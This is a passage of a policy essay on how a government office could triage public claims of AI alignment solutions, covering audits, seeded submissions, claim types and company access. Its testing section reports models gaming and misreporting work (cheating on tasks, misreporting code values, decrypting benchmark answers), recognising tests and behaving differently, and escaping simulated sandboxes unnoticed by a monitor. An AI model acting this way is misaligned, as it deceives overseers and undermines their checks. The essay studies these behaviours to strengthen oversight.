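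A partial lottery helps when more claims pass the quality bar than the office can review. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 to award grants for unconventional research. The draw removes bias from the final choice, so an unknown author has the same chance as a professor. It doesn't help a claim that readers wrongly put below the bar. It also throws away information if readers can rank the claims, and Siler and colleagues' results suggest that they often can. An office should therefore review the clearly stronger claims first and hold a draw among those it cannot rank. A claim that loses the draw may still be true, so it should be entered in the next one.

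### Auditing rejections and seeding the queue

An office can estimate what share of its rejected claims are sound by giving a random sample of them a full review. Suppose it reviews 300 and finds none that are sound. If 1% of all its rejected claims were sound, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The office can therefore be 95% confident only that the share is at most about 1%. In general, finding no sound claims in a sample of *n* puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n*.

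That 1% limit allows for up to about 100 sound claims among the invented office's 9,971 rejections, while the office finds only four. An audit that finds no sound claims is therefore consistent with both an excellent screen and one that misses 96% of the sound work it receives. The audit would also take 24,000 hours, four times as long as the rest of the office's work.

An audit can find more wrongly rejected claims if the office looks where mistakes are most likely. In the example, 475 claims pass the 10-minute screen but fail the 4-hour one, and about one in 1,060 of these is sound. Among claims that fail the 10-minute screen, only one in 19,000 is sound. Re-examining a claim that failed the 4-hour screen is therefore about 18 times as likely to uncover a sound one. However, the office can't measure the 10-minute screen's errors by auditing only these claims, so it should also include some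 that failed the 10-minute screen.

Auditors must not see the first verdict, because it could influence theirs. The 1963 conference was in effect a second opinion on Heegner's proof, and it repeated the first. Even a careful audit misses people who never submitted anything because they could not find a sponsor or endorser.

The office can measure the screen more directly by seeding the queue with submissions it knows to be sound and counting how many pass. If all 20 of 20 seeded submissions pass, the office can conclude with 95% confidence that the screen passes at least about 86% of similar work. If the true pass rate were 86%, the chance of all 20 passing would be 0.86^20, or about 5%.

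| Test | Result | Conclusion with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of 300 rejected claims | None sound | At most about 1% of rejected claims are sound |
| Full review of 3,000 rejected claims | None sound | At most about 0.1% of rejected claims are sound |
| 20 sound submissions in the queue | All 20 pass | The screen passes at least 86% of work like them |
| 20 sound submissions in the queue | 18 pass | The screen passes at least 72% of work like them |
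| 59 sound submissions in the queue | All 59 pass | The screen passes at least 95% of work like them |

Seeding needs far fewer submissions because the office already knows which of them are sound and does not have to search thousands of rejections for one. However, it only measures how the screen treats work that resembles the seeds. Twenty polished papers by professors would not measure how it treats a proof like Royen's. The seeds should therefore include awkward prose, unfamiliar notation and old-fashioned methods. They should also be unpublished, because a reader or an AI model may recognise a known result. Unpublished solutions like those behind the First Proof problems would be suitable. No set of seeds can represent the kinds of ideas that nobody at the office has thought of.

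An office can also test for bias by sending different readers the same sound argument in two versions, one that looks like an insider's work and one that looks like an outsider's. About two dozen readers per version would usually be enough to detect a bias as large as the gap between responses to Smith's name and Inoua's, but a smaller bias would take many more. The office should tell its staff that it runs such tests, and it should withdraw the test submissions before anyone spends 80 hours reviewing them.

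The easiest safeguard is to keep every rejected claim with the reason for rejecting it, and let the claimant have a copy. Staff can then search the archive whenever somebody proves a result, or run a better AI model over old rejections. A match only justifies another look, since a wrong proof can have a true conclusion, as every failed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. This method finds nothing until somebody else reaches the same result or a better reviewer rereads the claim. Rayleigh could recover Waterston's paper after 47 years because the Royal Society had kept it, but by then other physicists had redone the work.

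## What can be checked in a claimed alignment solution

Audits and seeded submissions are useful only if an office can tell which claims are sound. It can eventually do this for a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but often can't for a claimed alignment solution, because the alignment problem has no agreed statement and no single decisive test, and the AI system may behave differently under test than in real use.

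### No official problem and no decisive test

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, it could point to two statements in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, but alignment has no such description. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. A claimant who tested only current models could report excellent results without addressing the problem that worries him.

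Joseph Newman's energy machine could be tested by measuring whether it put out more energy than it took in, but no single measurement can show whether an alignment solution works. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the limits of three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators try to bring out bad behaviour. A fixed test covers only the risks its designers thought of. Monitoring can miss misbehaviour that leaves no visible trace. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the auditors may not have been good enough.

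### When the system recognises the test

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release, it looks for evaluation awareness, which is an AI system's recognition that it may be under test. In May 2026 AISI published a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how people might lose the ability to oversee AI (summarised in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The accompanying post, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that "Alignment is not solved".

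According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 went through one pre-release test in which, in 96% of runs, it considered whether it was being evaluated. The report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

Testers have often relied on this written reasoning to find out why a model did something, but models now need it less. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test could solve only six-minute problems.

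AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a model can do. A monitor checked the models' actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off and told it to escape, so the result does not show how often it would try without being asked. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

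Evaluation awareness can make a clean test result nearly worthless. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate *b* when it does not suspect a test, never misbehaves when it does, and suspects a test in a share *r* of the test runs. The tester will then measure

measured rate = (1 − r) × b

If *r* is 96% and *b* is 5%, the measured rate of misbehaviour is only 0.2%. If the model were always unsuspecting, 3,000 runs without misbehaviour would put the 95% upper limit on *b* at about 0.1%. But this model is unsuspecting in only 4% of runs, so only 120 of the 3,000 are informative and the limit is about 2.5%.

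That is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a correct description moved them in the opposite direction from a wrong one. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore look less safe than it is.

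*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a smaller experiment, run over a couple of days, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line revealed what the test was measuring.

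Fable 5.2 also cheated so rarely on most of peralice's other tasks that peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved this kind of cheating. The few runs that the automatic grader marked as cheating looked like false alarms at first, but the model had misreported the numbers its code used, in ways that changed what the solution did. An office could easily have accepted the low cheating rate as evidence of a solution if it had not checked those runs against the code.

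Models can also get round a test more directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a public test of web research and decrypted the answers. Testers cannot avoid the problem by using models from other countries. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

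A model can pass a test without recognising it as one and still behave badly elsewhere, because its training may have improved its behaviour only in situations like those in the test. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Hiding the signs of a test would not expose this problem, so testers have to try situations unlike the ones used in training.

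### Four types of alignment claim

An office can check much more once it knows what kind of claim it has received. The table sorts alignment claims into four types.

| Type of claim | What the claimant must state | Cheapest refutation test | Strongest available evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem under stated assumptions | Every assumption, and a formal definition of good behaviour | Look for an unsafe system that meets the definition, or a real one that breaks an assumption | A machine-checked proof, a statement audit, and measurements showing that a real system meets the assumptions | That the assumptions hold for other systems and conditions |
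| Training method with a measured effect | The models, the training data, the behaviour measured and the comparison | Repeat the measurement on scenarios the claimant has not seen | Independent teams get the same effect on several models and in unfamiliar situations | That the effect lasts in more capable models and in real use |
| Safety case for a named system | The exact version, its use, its safeguards and the acceptable risk | Attack the safeguard that the argument depends on most | Independent attackers with full access fail, and limited use goes as predicted | That later versions or other uses are safe |
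| Conceptual proposal | The failure it prevents, how it prevents it, and what would count against it | Describe a plausible system that follows the proposal and still fails | Experts try hard to find a counterexample and fail, and a prototype works | That the idea would work in a full-scale system |

**Theorems.** Suppose a claimant proves that an AI agent will always let its operators switch it off, provided its estimate of their wishes is never wrong by more than 5%. Lean confirms the proof, but a tester finds that an existing model's estimate is wrong by 30% on an ordinary request, so the theorem doesn't apply to that model.

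A weak definition can undermine a claimed solution as much as a false assumption can. If a theorem defines honesty as never stating a falsehood, a system that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements will satisfy it. A specialist may need only minutes to look for such a system, a check similar to replacing SAT with XOR-SAT in a claimed proof that P ≠ NP. Probabilistic guarantees also need checking, because a theorem that 99.99% of an agent's actions are safe still allows about 100 unsafe actions per million and may cover only situations like those in the training data.

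**Training methods.** Suppose a claimant reports that a model lied in 20% of 1,000 test conversations before a new training method was applied and in 1% afterward. An independent tester writes 1,000 new conversations on different subjects, and the trained model lies in 15% of them. The method has a real but small effect on the new subjects, and most of the improvement was specific to the original test.

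The tester should also check how often the trained model refuses to answer, since a model that refuses everything never lies. Another easy check is to compare the trained model with the untrained one given a written instruction to be honest. If the instruction works equally well, the training has added little.

For a method that claims to detect hidden misbehaviour, an auditing game provides stronger evidence than ordinary tests. One team gives some models a hidden flaw, and another team tries to identify them. The first team knows which models have the flaw, so the game measures both missed flaws and false alarms. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. AISI used such a game in 2025 to evaluate ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability.

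A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer argues that its model can safely manage a hospital's appointments because a monitor stops any harmful change. Testers try 20 harmful changes in a copy of the booking system, and the monitor misses four. The case fails as written, though the developer could submit a new one in which a staff member approves every change.

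A safety case often relies on several safeguards, which can share blind spots just as two screens can. A reader can ask, for example, whether two monitors use the same AI model. If a safety case relies on a model's written reasoning, AISI's findings suggest also asking whether the model could do the harmful task without writing anything down.

**Conceptual proposals.** Suppose someone proposes that AI systems should care for people as parents care for children. A reader objects that such a system might keep people dependent on it because dependence looks like successful care. The author must then explain what would prevent this. Saying only that the system would "truly" care does not answer the objection.

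Conceptual proposals are the hardest type to refute, because an author can always add another condition, and the easiest to produce with a chatbot. An office could ask the author to name in advance one observation that would show the idea to be wrong. An outsider needs no special resources to do this, and a proposal whose author cannot name such an observation isn't ready for expert review. A good proposal can later become one of the other types if somebody turns it into a theorem or a training method.

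Many submissions will mix the types. An author might report a careful experiment on one small model, then argue informally that the method would work on any future system. The office should judge the two parts separately, because the experiment may be useful even if the argument is wrong.

### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, has judged conceptual proposals by looking for counterexamples. In December 2021 it published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to tell people what it knows. The report's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the predictor may have worked this out, but a person watching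 the video will still see a diamond. ARC wanted a way to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions truthfully using what the predictor knows.

The obvious method, training the reporter on questions that people can answer themselves, cannot distinguish a reporter that passes on the predictor's information from one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both would do equally well however many such questions are used, because they give different answers only when the video would fool people, and in those cases people cannot supply the right answer for training.

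ARC treated the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker then describes a plausible outcome of the training in which the reporter still says what people would believe. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to change the method. Neither needs to run an experiment or wait for a more capable AI system, so this is a low-effort way to refute a proposed method.

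In January and February 2022, ARC invited anyone to submit a method and offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. It had already published its own ideas and the counterexamples that defeated them, so entrants could avoid repeating known failures. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

About 16% of the proposals won a prize, but none solved the problem. ARC paid for ideas that improved on what it had, and it could still describe ways for the winning methods to fail. For instance, some entrants suggested rewarding the reporter for answers that another AI system found useful. A breaker can reply that the reporter might tell people what they expect to hear while hiding useful information in its answers, using a code people can't read.

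ARC then took a more mathematical approach, trying to develop a theory of "heuristic arguments" that would explain why a neural network behaves as it does and help detect when the network gives a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason. In 2023, a team at the research group EleutherAI trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt, and found that it could often recover the right answer from the models' internal activity. This is encouraging, but the team had planted the mistakes itself and knew the right answers, whereas ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst plausible case.

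Under this strict standard, a breaker can reject a method because of a scenario that may never occur, so judging by counterexample probably causes more false rejections than testing would. The judges also have to decide which scenarios are plausible, which reasonable people can disagree about. But the builder gets a specific objection to answer. An office could use counterexamples to decide which conceptual proposals need more work, without treating them as final proof that an idea is useless.

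### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 the Alignment Journal, a new venue for finished papers, began inviting selected authors to submit work. An early announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, describes plans to pay reviewers and have them write a summary of each paper for readers. At launch the Journal had eight senior editors and seven advisers, including Christiano. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so an office should confirm that they are open before sending outsiders there.

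The Journal's three main criteria are that a paper must be correct, improve the principled understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors want theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments that are precise enough to refute. They also want more negative results, such as counterexamples and refutations of published work, so someone with a good refutation would have somewhere to publish it.

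The editors desk-reject several common kinds of paper, including:

- tests of what models can do or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- training techniques that lack a principled basis and rest mainly on performance
- reports of what researchers found inside a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- position papers without a strong technical or conceptual contribution

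Of the four types, these rules suit theorems and conceptual proposals, if the theorem is good and the proposal is precise enough. A training method with a measured effect also needs some theory behind it to qualify. A safety case is a poor fit because its conclusion applies only to one named system. That is reasonable for a journal that wants lasting results, but a government may care most about whether a model that people will use next month is safe. The office therefore can't rely on the Journal to check safety cases.

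Abstract philosophical work is hard to check. In the discussion of *An alignment journal coming soon*, one reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the Journal would accept very speculative work. The reader acknowledged that reviewers would find such work especially hard to judge. The organisers replied that they had discussed the question a lot.

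The Journal lists manuscripts under review on its homepage, and people with an account can nominate themselves to review one. This could have helped with Yitang Zhang's proof, which nearly stalled for lack of a referee. The editors still need to check volunteers for conflicts of interest, since an author's friends and rivals are among the people most likely to volunteer. Self-nomination also helps less when a paper looks so dull or strange that nobody chooses it.

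The Journal keeps reviewers anonymous during the review but publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper, according to *An Alignment Journal*, a post on its features and policies. This rewards careful reviewing and discourages reviewers from approving work they have not understood. It may also make them too strict, because they can be publicly linked to an unsound paper they approved but not to a sound one they rejected.

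The Journal also requires a public preprint on arXiv or one of a few similar servers, which may be difficult for outsiders without an arXiv endorser. It makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't accept, such as position papers, and invites authors to email the editors with questions.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds alignment research through the Alignment Project, which the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists among its research investments. The project launched in July 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Its first round attracted roughly 800 applications, and in February 2026 AISI announced 60 awards, about one for every 13 applications.

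This rate is much higher than the energy inventions programme's 2.2%, but the two figures measure different things because the energy programme's reviewers had an invention to assess, while the Alignment Project's reviewers had to predict whether planned research would be useful. A funder of this kind can help a claimant who has a promising method but no means of testing it, for instance by paying for a small replication.

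### LessWrong's moderators

Many people with an alignment idea but no institutional affiliation post it on the forum LessWrong, where professional researchers also publish. Moderators review new users' first posts before they go live, and publish the rejected ones with a short reason. LessWrong's *Moderation Log* showed ten rejected posts at one point in mid-2025. Moderators had rejected seven because an AI model had written them or contributed too much, an eighth because it was "Not obviously not Language Model", and the other two as "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". Several of the ten described new theories of mind or new AI architectures, often developed in long conversations with a chatbot.

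Publishing rejections lets anyone look for mistakes, which is impossible with the Clay Mathematics Institute's closed records. The log contains at least one surprising entry, a rejected comment from someone who had taught a course on AI safety at Princeton and offered to share the materials. But the stated reasons for rejection are mostly about who or what wrote the text. An author can't respond to a reason like "difficult to evaluate". Asking the author to state the claim in one sentence and name a result that would refute it would be almost as quick, and more useful.

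LessWrong tightened its rules on AI-written text in 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put text that an AI model wrote or substantially edited into labelled blocks. It allows light AI editing and the use of AI for research or code. The site automatically rejects a post if a detector finds too much unlabelled AI text, and this now applies to established users as well as new ones. The moderators mainly argue that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes, so it is a problem if a reader asks why the author is so confident of a statement that the author neither wrote nor believes.

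Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his popular posts, which he had written with substantial help from AI. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had scored them all at zero. They also offered to check other heavily edited posts if authors contacted them before publication. The exception is sensible, but a newcomer is less likely to know about it or get the benefit of the doubt.

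Another commenter complained that the policy would shut out good automated research. Authors who did good work with AI would also have to persuade people to read it despite the label, and the commenter thought doing good work should be enough. The people best at producing such work might also be outsiders with no reputation to attract readers. The commenter suggested filtering posts by content, or giving users with a good record credit that they would lose if they repeatedly posted rubbish.

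A moderator answered that AI models could not yet produce alignment research useful enough to justify the effort of having a human expert verify it, and cited the rejected posts as evidence of what unlabelled AI text would bring. The moderator expected most automated alignment research to come first from AI companies, whose staff would have little trouble finding readers. The moderator's view of AI-written research fairly described the forum's queue in early 2026, but the argument is weaker after a year in which AI models proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Still, success in mathematics doesn't show that the same models can produce a sound safety case or a good conceptual proposal.

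An office could resolve much of this disagreement by treating each type of claim differently. It doesn't matter who wrote a theorem if the proof passes a computer check and a person has audited the statement and assumptions. The same is true of a training method if the claimant supplies code that another team can run. With a conceptual proposal, the office needs someone who understands the idea and can answer objections, so it can reasonably insist that the claimant answer them without passing each question to a chatbot.

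LessWrong's earlier rules, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, also made an exception for AI agents, which could post without a human collaborator if they had information that was not widely known and a considered belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. Such a post might report a flaw that a safety method's developers had missed. A screening office would have no reason to trust the agent's account by itself, but it could check a specific flaw with the same tests it would use if a person had reported it.

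## A triage procedure for a government office

A government office could combine these practices into a six-step procedure for sorting alignment claims submitted by the public. No government has tried the procedure below, and its time limits and staff numbers are estimates. Anybody could submit a claim without a degree, a sponsor or a fee. The office would produce a short list of claims worth studying and give a reason for every refusal.

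### Publishing the problems and asking for two pages

The office starts by publishing a set of problem statements, each with a list of approaches that have already failed and an explanation of why they failed. The Alignment Research Center did this before its contest, and the Naval Consulting Board's bulletins served a similar purpose.

Each statement should name a system, a behaviour and the conditions under which the behaviour must hold. For example, the goal might be to find a way to train a particular open-weight model (one whose files anybody can download) to admit, when asked, that it cheated on programming tasks. The model would have to admit it at least 95% of the time on tasks the claimant has not seen, while refusing no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Using an open-weight model lets outsiders work on the problem without a company's permission. The office should keep its test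 tasks secret so that claimants cannot train a model to pass them.

It should also accept claims that fit none of the statements, because a good idea may be on a subject nobody has asked about, as Ruggles's machine for training pilots was.

Claimants then send a two-page summary. In it, they state which of the four types of claim they are making, every assumption the claim depends on, and one result that would refute it. They also list earlier submissions, reviews and any public criticism that they know of. Such a list would have alerted *Frontiers of Computer Science* to the rebuttal of Xu and Zhou's preprint. Claimants can attach a full proof, code or data.

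The claim "My method aligns any AI system" would fail this check. A claimant could write instead that a named model lies in fewer than 2% of new conversations after the training, and that a rate above 5% in an independent test would refute the claim. An assistant can tell these two claims apart without judging whether the method works. Claimants may use AI to write the summary, and the office should not penalize them for it.

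### Refuting, checking and refusing

A case officer moves the author's name and employer to a separate file and checks the submission history. A technical reader then spends about an hour and a half trying to refute the claim, using the quickest test for its type and starting with the hardest step. The reader can ask an AI model for specific objections but must confirm any it produces. The office refuses the claim only if a second reader agrees that the objection is correct. A few times a year, each reader can also keep a claim that a colleague wants to refuse.

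Readers at this stage work quickly, so an author's name can sway their judgement. Reviewers of a finance paper co-written by Vernon Smith judged it far more harshly when they saw only his little-known co-author's name. Hiding names works less well for claims that are already public, so readers should record whether they recognised the author.

Claims that survive take one of three routes. A theorem with a machine-checked proof goes to a specialist, who runs the proof checkers, audits the statement and compares the assumptions with a real system. A training method or safety case goes to a team that runs its own test. The team and the claimant agree on the terms beforehand, to avoid a dispute like the one over how to test Joseph Newman's machine. Conceptual proposals, and theorems without a formal proof, go to two outside experts. The office pays the experts and assigns them the next claim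 in line, so that a good claim doesn't stall as Yitang Zhang's paper nearly did.

The office gives one specific reason for each refusal, such as a false assumption or a system that meets the claimant's definition and still misbehaves. Claimants may resubmit once in any 12 months, as soon as the next day if they think the office made a mistake. The resubmission must answer the stated reason, and a different reader handles it. This combines the appeal that helped some energy inventors with the limits that computer science journals place on repeat attempts. A corrected machine-checked proof shouldn't count towards the limit if it proves a statement the office has already audited, because checking it again takes almost no staff time.

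The last step is to plant sound submissions in the queue as tests and audit a sample of refusals. Someone outside the unit should do this, since the unit's managers have a reason to choose easy test cases.

| Step | Who does it | Time limit | How it can go wrong | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish problems and failed approaches | Specialists who favour different approaches | Revise every year | A statement rules out a good idea | Readers keep rescuing claims that fit no statement |
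| Check the two-page summary | A trained assistant | 10 working days | Chatbots fill it in convincingly, or honest outsiders misunderstand it | Nearly every claim passes, or most refused claimants succeed after rewording |
| Try to refute the claim | Two technical readers who don't see names | 30 working days | Readers share a blind spot or expect to say no | Seeded sound claims fail |
| Check the survivors | A proof specialist, a test team or two outside experts | One month for a formal proof, four months for the rest | The check measures the wrong thing | Other teams cannot reproduce the result |
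| Give a reason and allow a resubmission | The reader who found the fault, then a different reader | Send the reason with the decision | The reason is vague or wrong | Second readers overturn many refusals |
| Seed and audit the queue | An auditor from outside the unit | Report twice a year | The seeds look too much like insiders' work | Staff can pick out the seeds |

### 2,000 submissions a year

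Suppose the office receives 2,000 submissions a year, including resubmissions, and 20 are sound, meaning the claim is true and worth a researcher's time. All figures in this example are invented. The two-page check passes 90% of sound claims and half of the unsound ones, roughly the share that passed the energy programme's initial check. The refutation tests pass 90% of the sound claims they receive and 10% of the unsound ones. The final checks pass 90% of the remaining sound claims and 5% of the remaining unsound ones.

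| Work | Claims | Hours per claim | Total hours | Sound claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statements | | | 600 | |
| Two-page check | 2,000 | 0.25 | 500 | 18 |
| Refutation tests | 1,008 | 2 | 2,016 | 16.2 |
| Formal checking | 10 | 20 | 200 | |
| Tests run by the office | 45 | 100 | 4,500 | |
| Expert review | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 14.6 from all three routes |
| Writing reasons for refusal | 1,980 | 0.25 | 495 | |
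| Seeds and audits | | | 2,215 | |
| Management and case files | | | 1,000 | |
| Total | | | 13,926 | 14.6 |

The office would need nearly nine full-time staff, if each works 1,600 hours a year. It would pass 19 or 20 claims, about three quarters of which would be sound. On average, the office would spend about 950 staff hours for each sound claim it found.

The hours for seeds and audits cover 60 seeds, at eight hours each to prepare and put through the first two screens, and reviews of 40 refused claims, at 40 hours each. If the two screens pass 81% of sound claims, about 49 of the 60 seeds should get through. At that rate, 40 or fewer would get through less than 1% of the time, so a result that low would give the office good reason to retrain its readers or change the tests. The 40 reviews are too few to measure how much sound work the office loses, but they can show what kinds of mistakes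 readers make. Most of the reviews should cover claims that failed the refutation tests, where wrongly refused work is easier to find.

The total depends most on how many unsound claims survive the refutation tests. If 30% survived instead of 10%, the office would need about 12,200 more hours, and only about half of the claims it passed would be sound. This could easily happen if many of the claims were conceptual proposals, which are the hardest to refute. If each test took 300 hours instead of 100, the total would rise by 9,000 hours.

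The number of sound claims hardly affects the workload, but it determines whether the work is worthwhile. If only two of the 2,000 claims were sound, the office would spend about 9,000 hours for each sound claim it found, and fewer than a quarter of the claims it passed would be sound. An office should therefore try the procedure for a year or two before committing to it permanently.

If submissions rose to 20,000 but the number of sound ones stayed the same, this procedure would take about 96,000 hours, the work of 60 full-time staff. The office would then need a partial lottery like the one New Zealand uses for research grants, and it should tell claimants who aren't drawn that nobody has found a fault in their work.

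### AI companies' claims about their own systems

The alignment claims most likely to change government policy come from the companies that build AI systems. A company might say a new training method has removed deception from its next model, then ask a government to drop a safety requirement. The office should handle these claims in a separate queue because they need larger tests and faster answers.

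A company's researchers know more about their model than anybody else does, so the base rate of sound claims may well be higher in this queue. Under the cost rule, that can justify skipping the two-page check and the refutation tests and going straight to a full check. The full check is still necessary, because the company benefits if the office wrongly accepts its claim, and other people may bear much of the harm. A senior Navy technologist's support helped Salvatore Pais get a patent on a craft that nobody had shown to work. Hiding the company's name would be pointless, since everyone can identify the model.

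The companies have promised some checking of their own. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment provides for independent audits, controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, and a board-level committee to review progress. The White House announced no way to enforce it. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

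That difficulty is a reason to arrange proper access, because a company's own staff can also struggle to get a warning heard. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to emails the newspaper saw, OpenAI executives had called for faster testing, and the appropriate security checks did not take place.

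To check a company's claim about a model, the office would need the following access.

| Access | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact version that customers will use, with a digital fingerprint of its files | The result applies only to that version |
| The same model without its added safeguards | The tester can tell whether the model or a filter prevents the harm |
| The model as it was before the new training | The tester can measure what the training changed |
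| The model's full written reasoning | The tester can estimate how often the model suspects a test |
| A description of the training data and the company's own tests | The tester can write scenarios unlike either |
| Private use of the model in large volumes | The company can't see the scenarios and train on them |
| Records of real use, with personal details removed | The tester can compare behaviour under test with behaviour elsewhere |

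If the model treats 96% of runs as possible tests and always behaves well in those, the tester needs 75,000 runs to get 3,000 informative ones. Even then, the model might behave differently in real use, where the stakes and tools differ. Making the tests harder to recognise would usually be better than paying for so many runs.

The company should also hand over the results of all its own tests, including the unfavorable results. It doesn't have to hand over the model, because testers can work on the company's computers or in a secure laboratory, provided the company cannot watch the tests as they run. Both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as failure and how many attempts the company gets.

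If the company refuses reasonable terms, the office should state publicly that it could not assess the claim. It should not call the claim false, since an honest company may have good reasons to protect its model. But a government should not relax a rule because of a claim that nobody outside the company could check.

### Conflicts of interest

Staff and outside reviewers should declare shares, funding, job offers and recent employment. Nobody should judge a claim from a company that employed or funded them in the past two years, or from one of that company's direct competitors. People who favour a rival method can send in objections but should not make the decision, as Nevil Maskelyne helped to do in John Harrison's case. If a member of the office's staff submits a claim, somebody outside the office should choose the reviewers and keep their names secret, much as the ACM does with papers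 by its editors.

The office also should not rely on a company's AI model to look for faults in claims by that company or its competitors.

The field is small, so a strict rule against conflicts of interest might leave nobody qualified to review some claims. In that case, the office could use two reviewers with opposing interests and publish those interests. It should also rely more on measurements than on opinions, since measurements settled the dispute over Newman's machine.

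Money is another source of bias. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays will want the company's business again next year. The office should choose the auditor, and the company should pay the office a fixed fee whatever the result.

### "Worth studying" and "safe to rely on"

The office should distinguish between finding a claim "worth studying" and finding it "safe to rely on." The first means that the claim has survived the checks and deserves researchers' time. The second means that people may use a particular system for a particular purpose because of the claim. The six-step procedure can lead only to the first finding.

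The evidence needed for the two findings differs enormously. Suppose that studying a claim costs 40 hours, and that a sound one is worth 4,000 hours. Under the cost rule, it is worth studying if its chance of being sound is above 1%. Relying on it makes sense only when

q × B > (1 − q) × D

where *q* is the chance that the claim is sound, *B* is the total benefit of relying on it if it is, and *D* is the damage if it isn't. If the damage would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, *q* must be above 99.9%.

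In the worked example, a claim that passes every step has about a 75% chance of being sound, or odds of 3 to 1. Reaching 99.9% means raising the odds to 999 to 1, so additional evidence must multiply them by 333. Suppose a test always passes a sound claim and passes one in ten unsound ones. Passing such a test multiplies the odds by ten, so the office would need three of them. Their mistakes would have to be independent, so running the same test three times would not be enough.

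A different panel should decide whether a claim is safe to rely on, since people who championed an idea through the first procedure may judge it too favorably. The panel should issue its finding as a decision on a safety case that names the model version, the use, the safeguards, the acceptable risk and an expiry date. The decision should lapse early if the company changes the model or a safeguard, or if an incident shows that an assumption was wrong. The panel can approve a low-risk use first and allow more as good results come in.

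### US rules on unsolicited proposals

*Subpart 15.6* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, already sets rules for proposals that agencies didn't request. A valid unsolicited proposal must be innovative, the sender's own work and detailed enough for the agency to judge whether supporting it could be worthwhile. A contact point in the agency checks that the proposal meets these requirements, fits the agency's mission and has overall merit. If it passes, the contact point promptly acknowledges it and arranges a full evaluation. If it fails, the agency must promptly send the sender its reasons in writing.

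The Commerce Department oversees the main US centre for testing AI. As of November 2024, its contracting offices had ten working days to check whether a proposal met content and marking requirements (*48 C.F.R. § 1315.606*). That suggests ten working days is a realistic limit for the two-page check.

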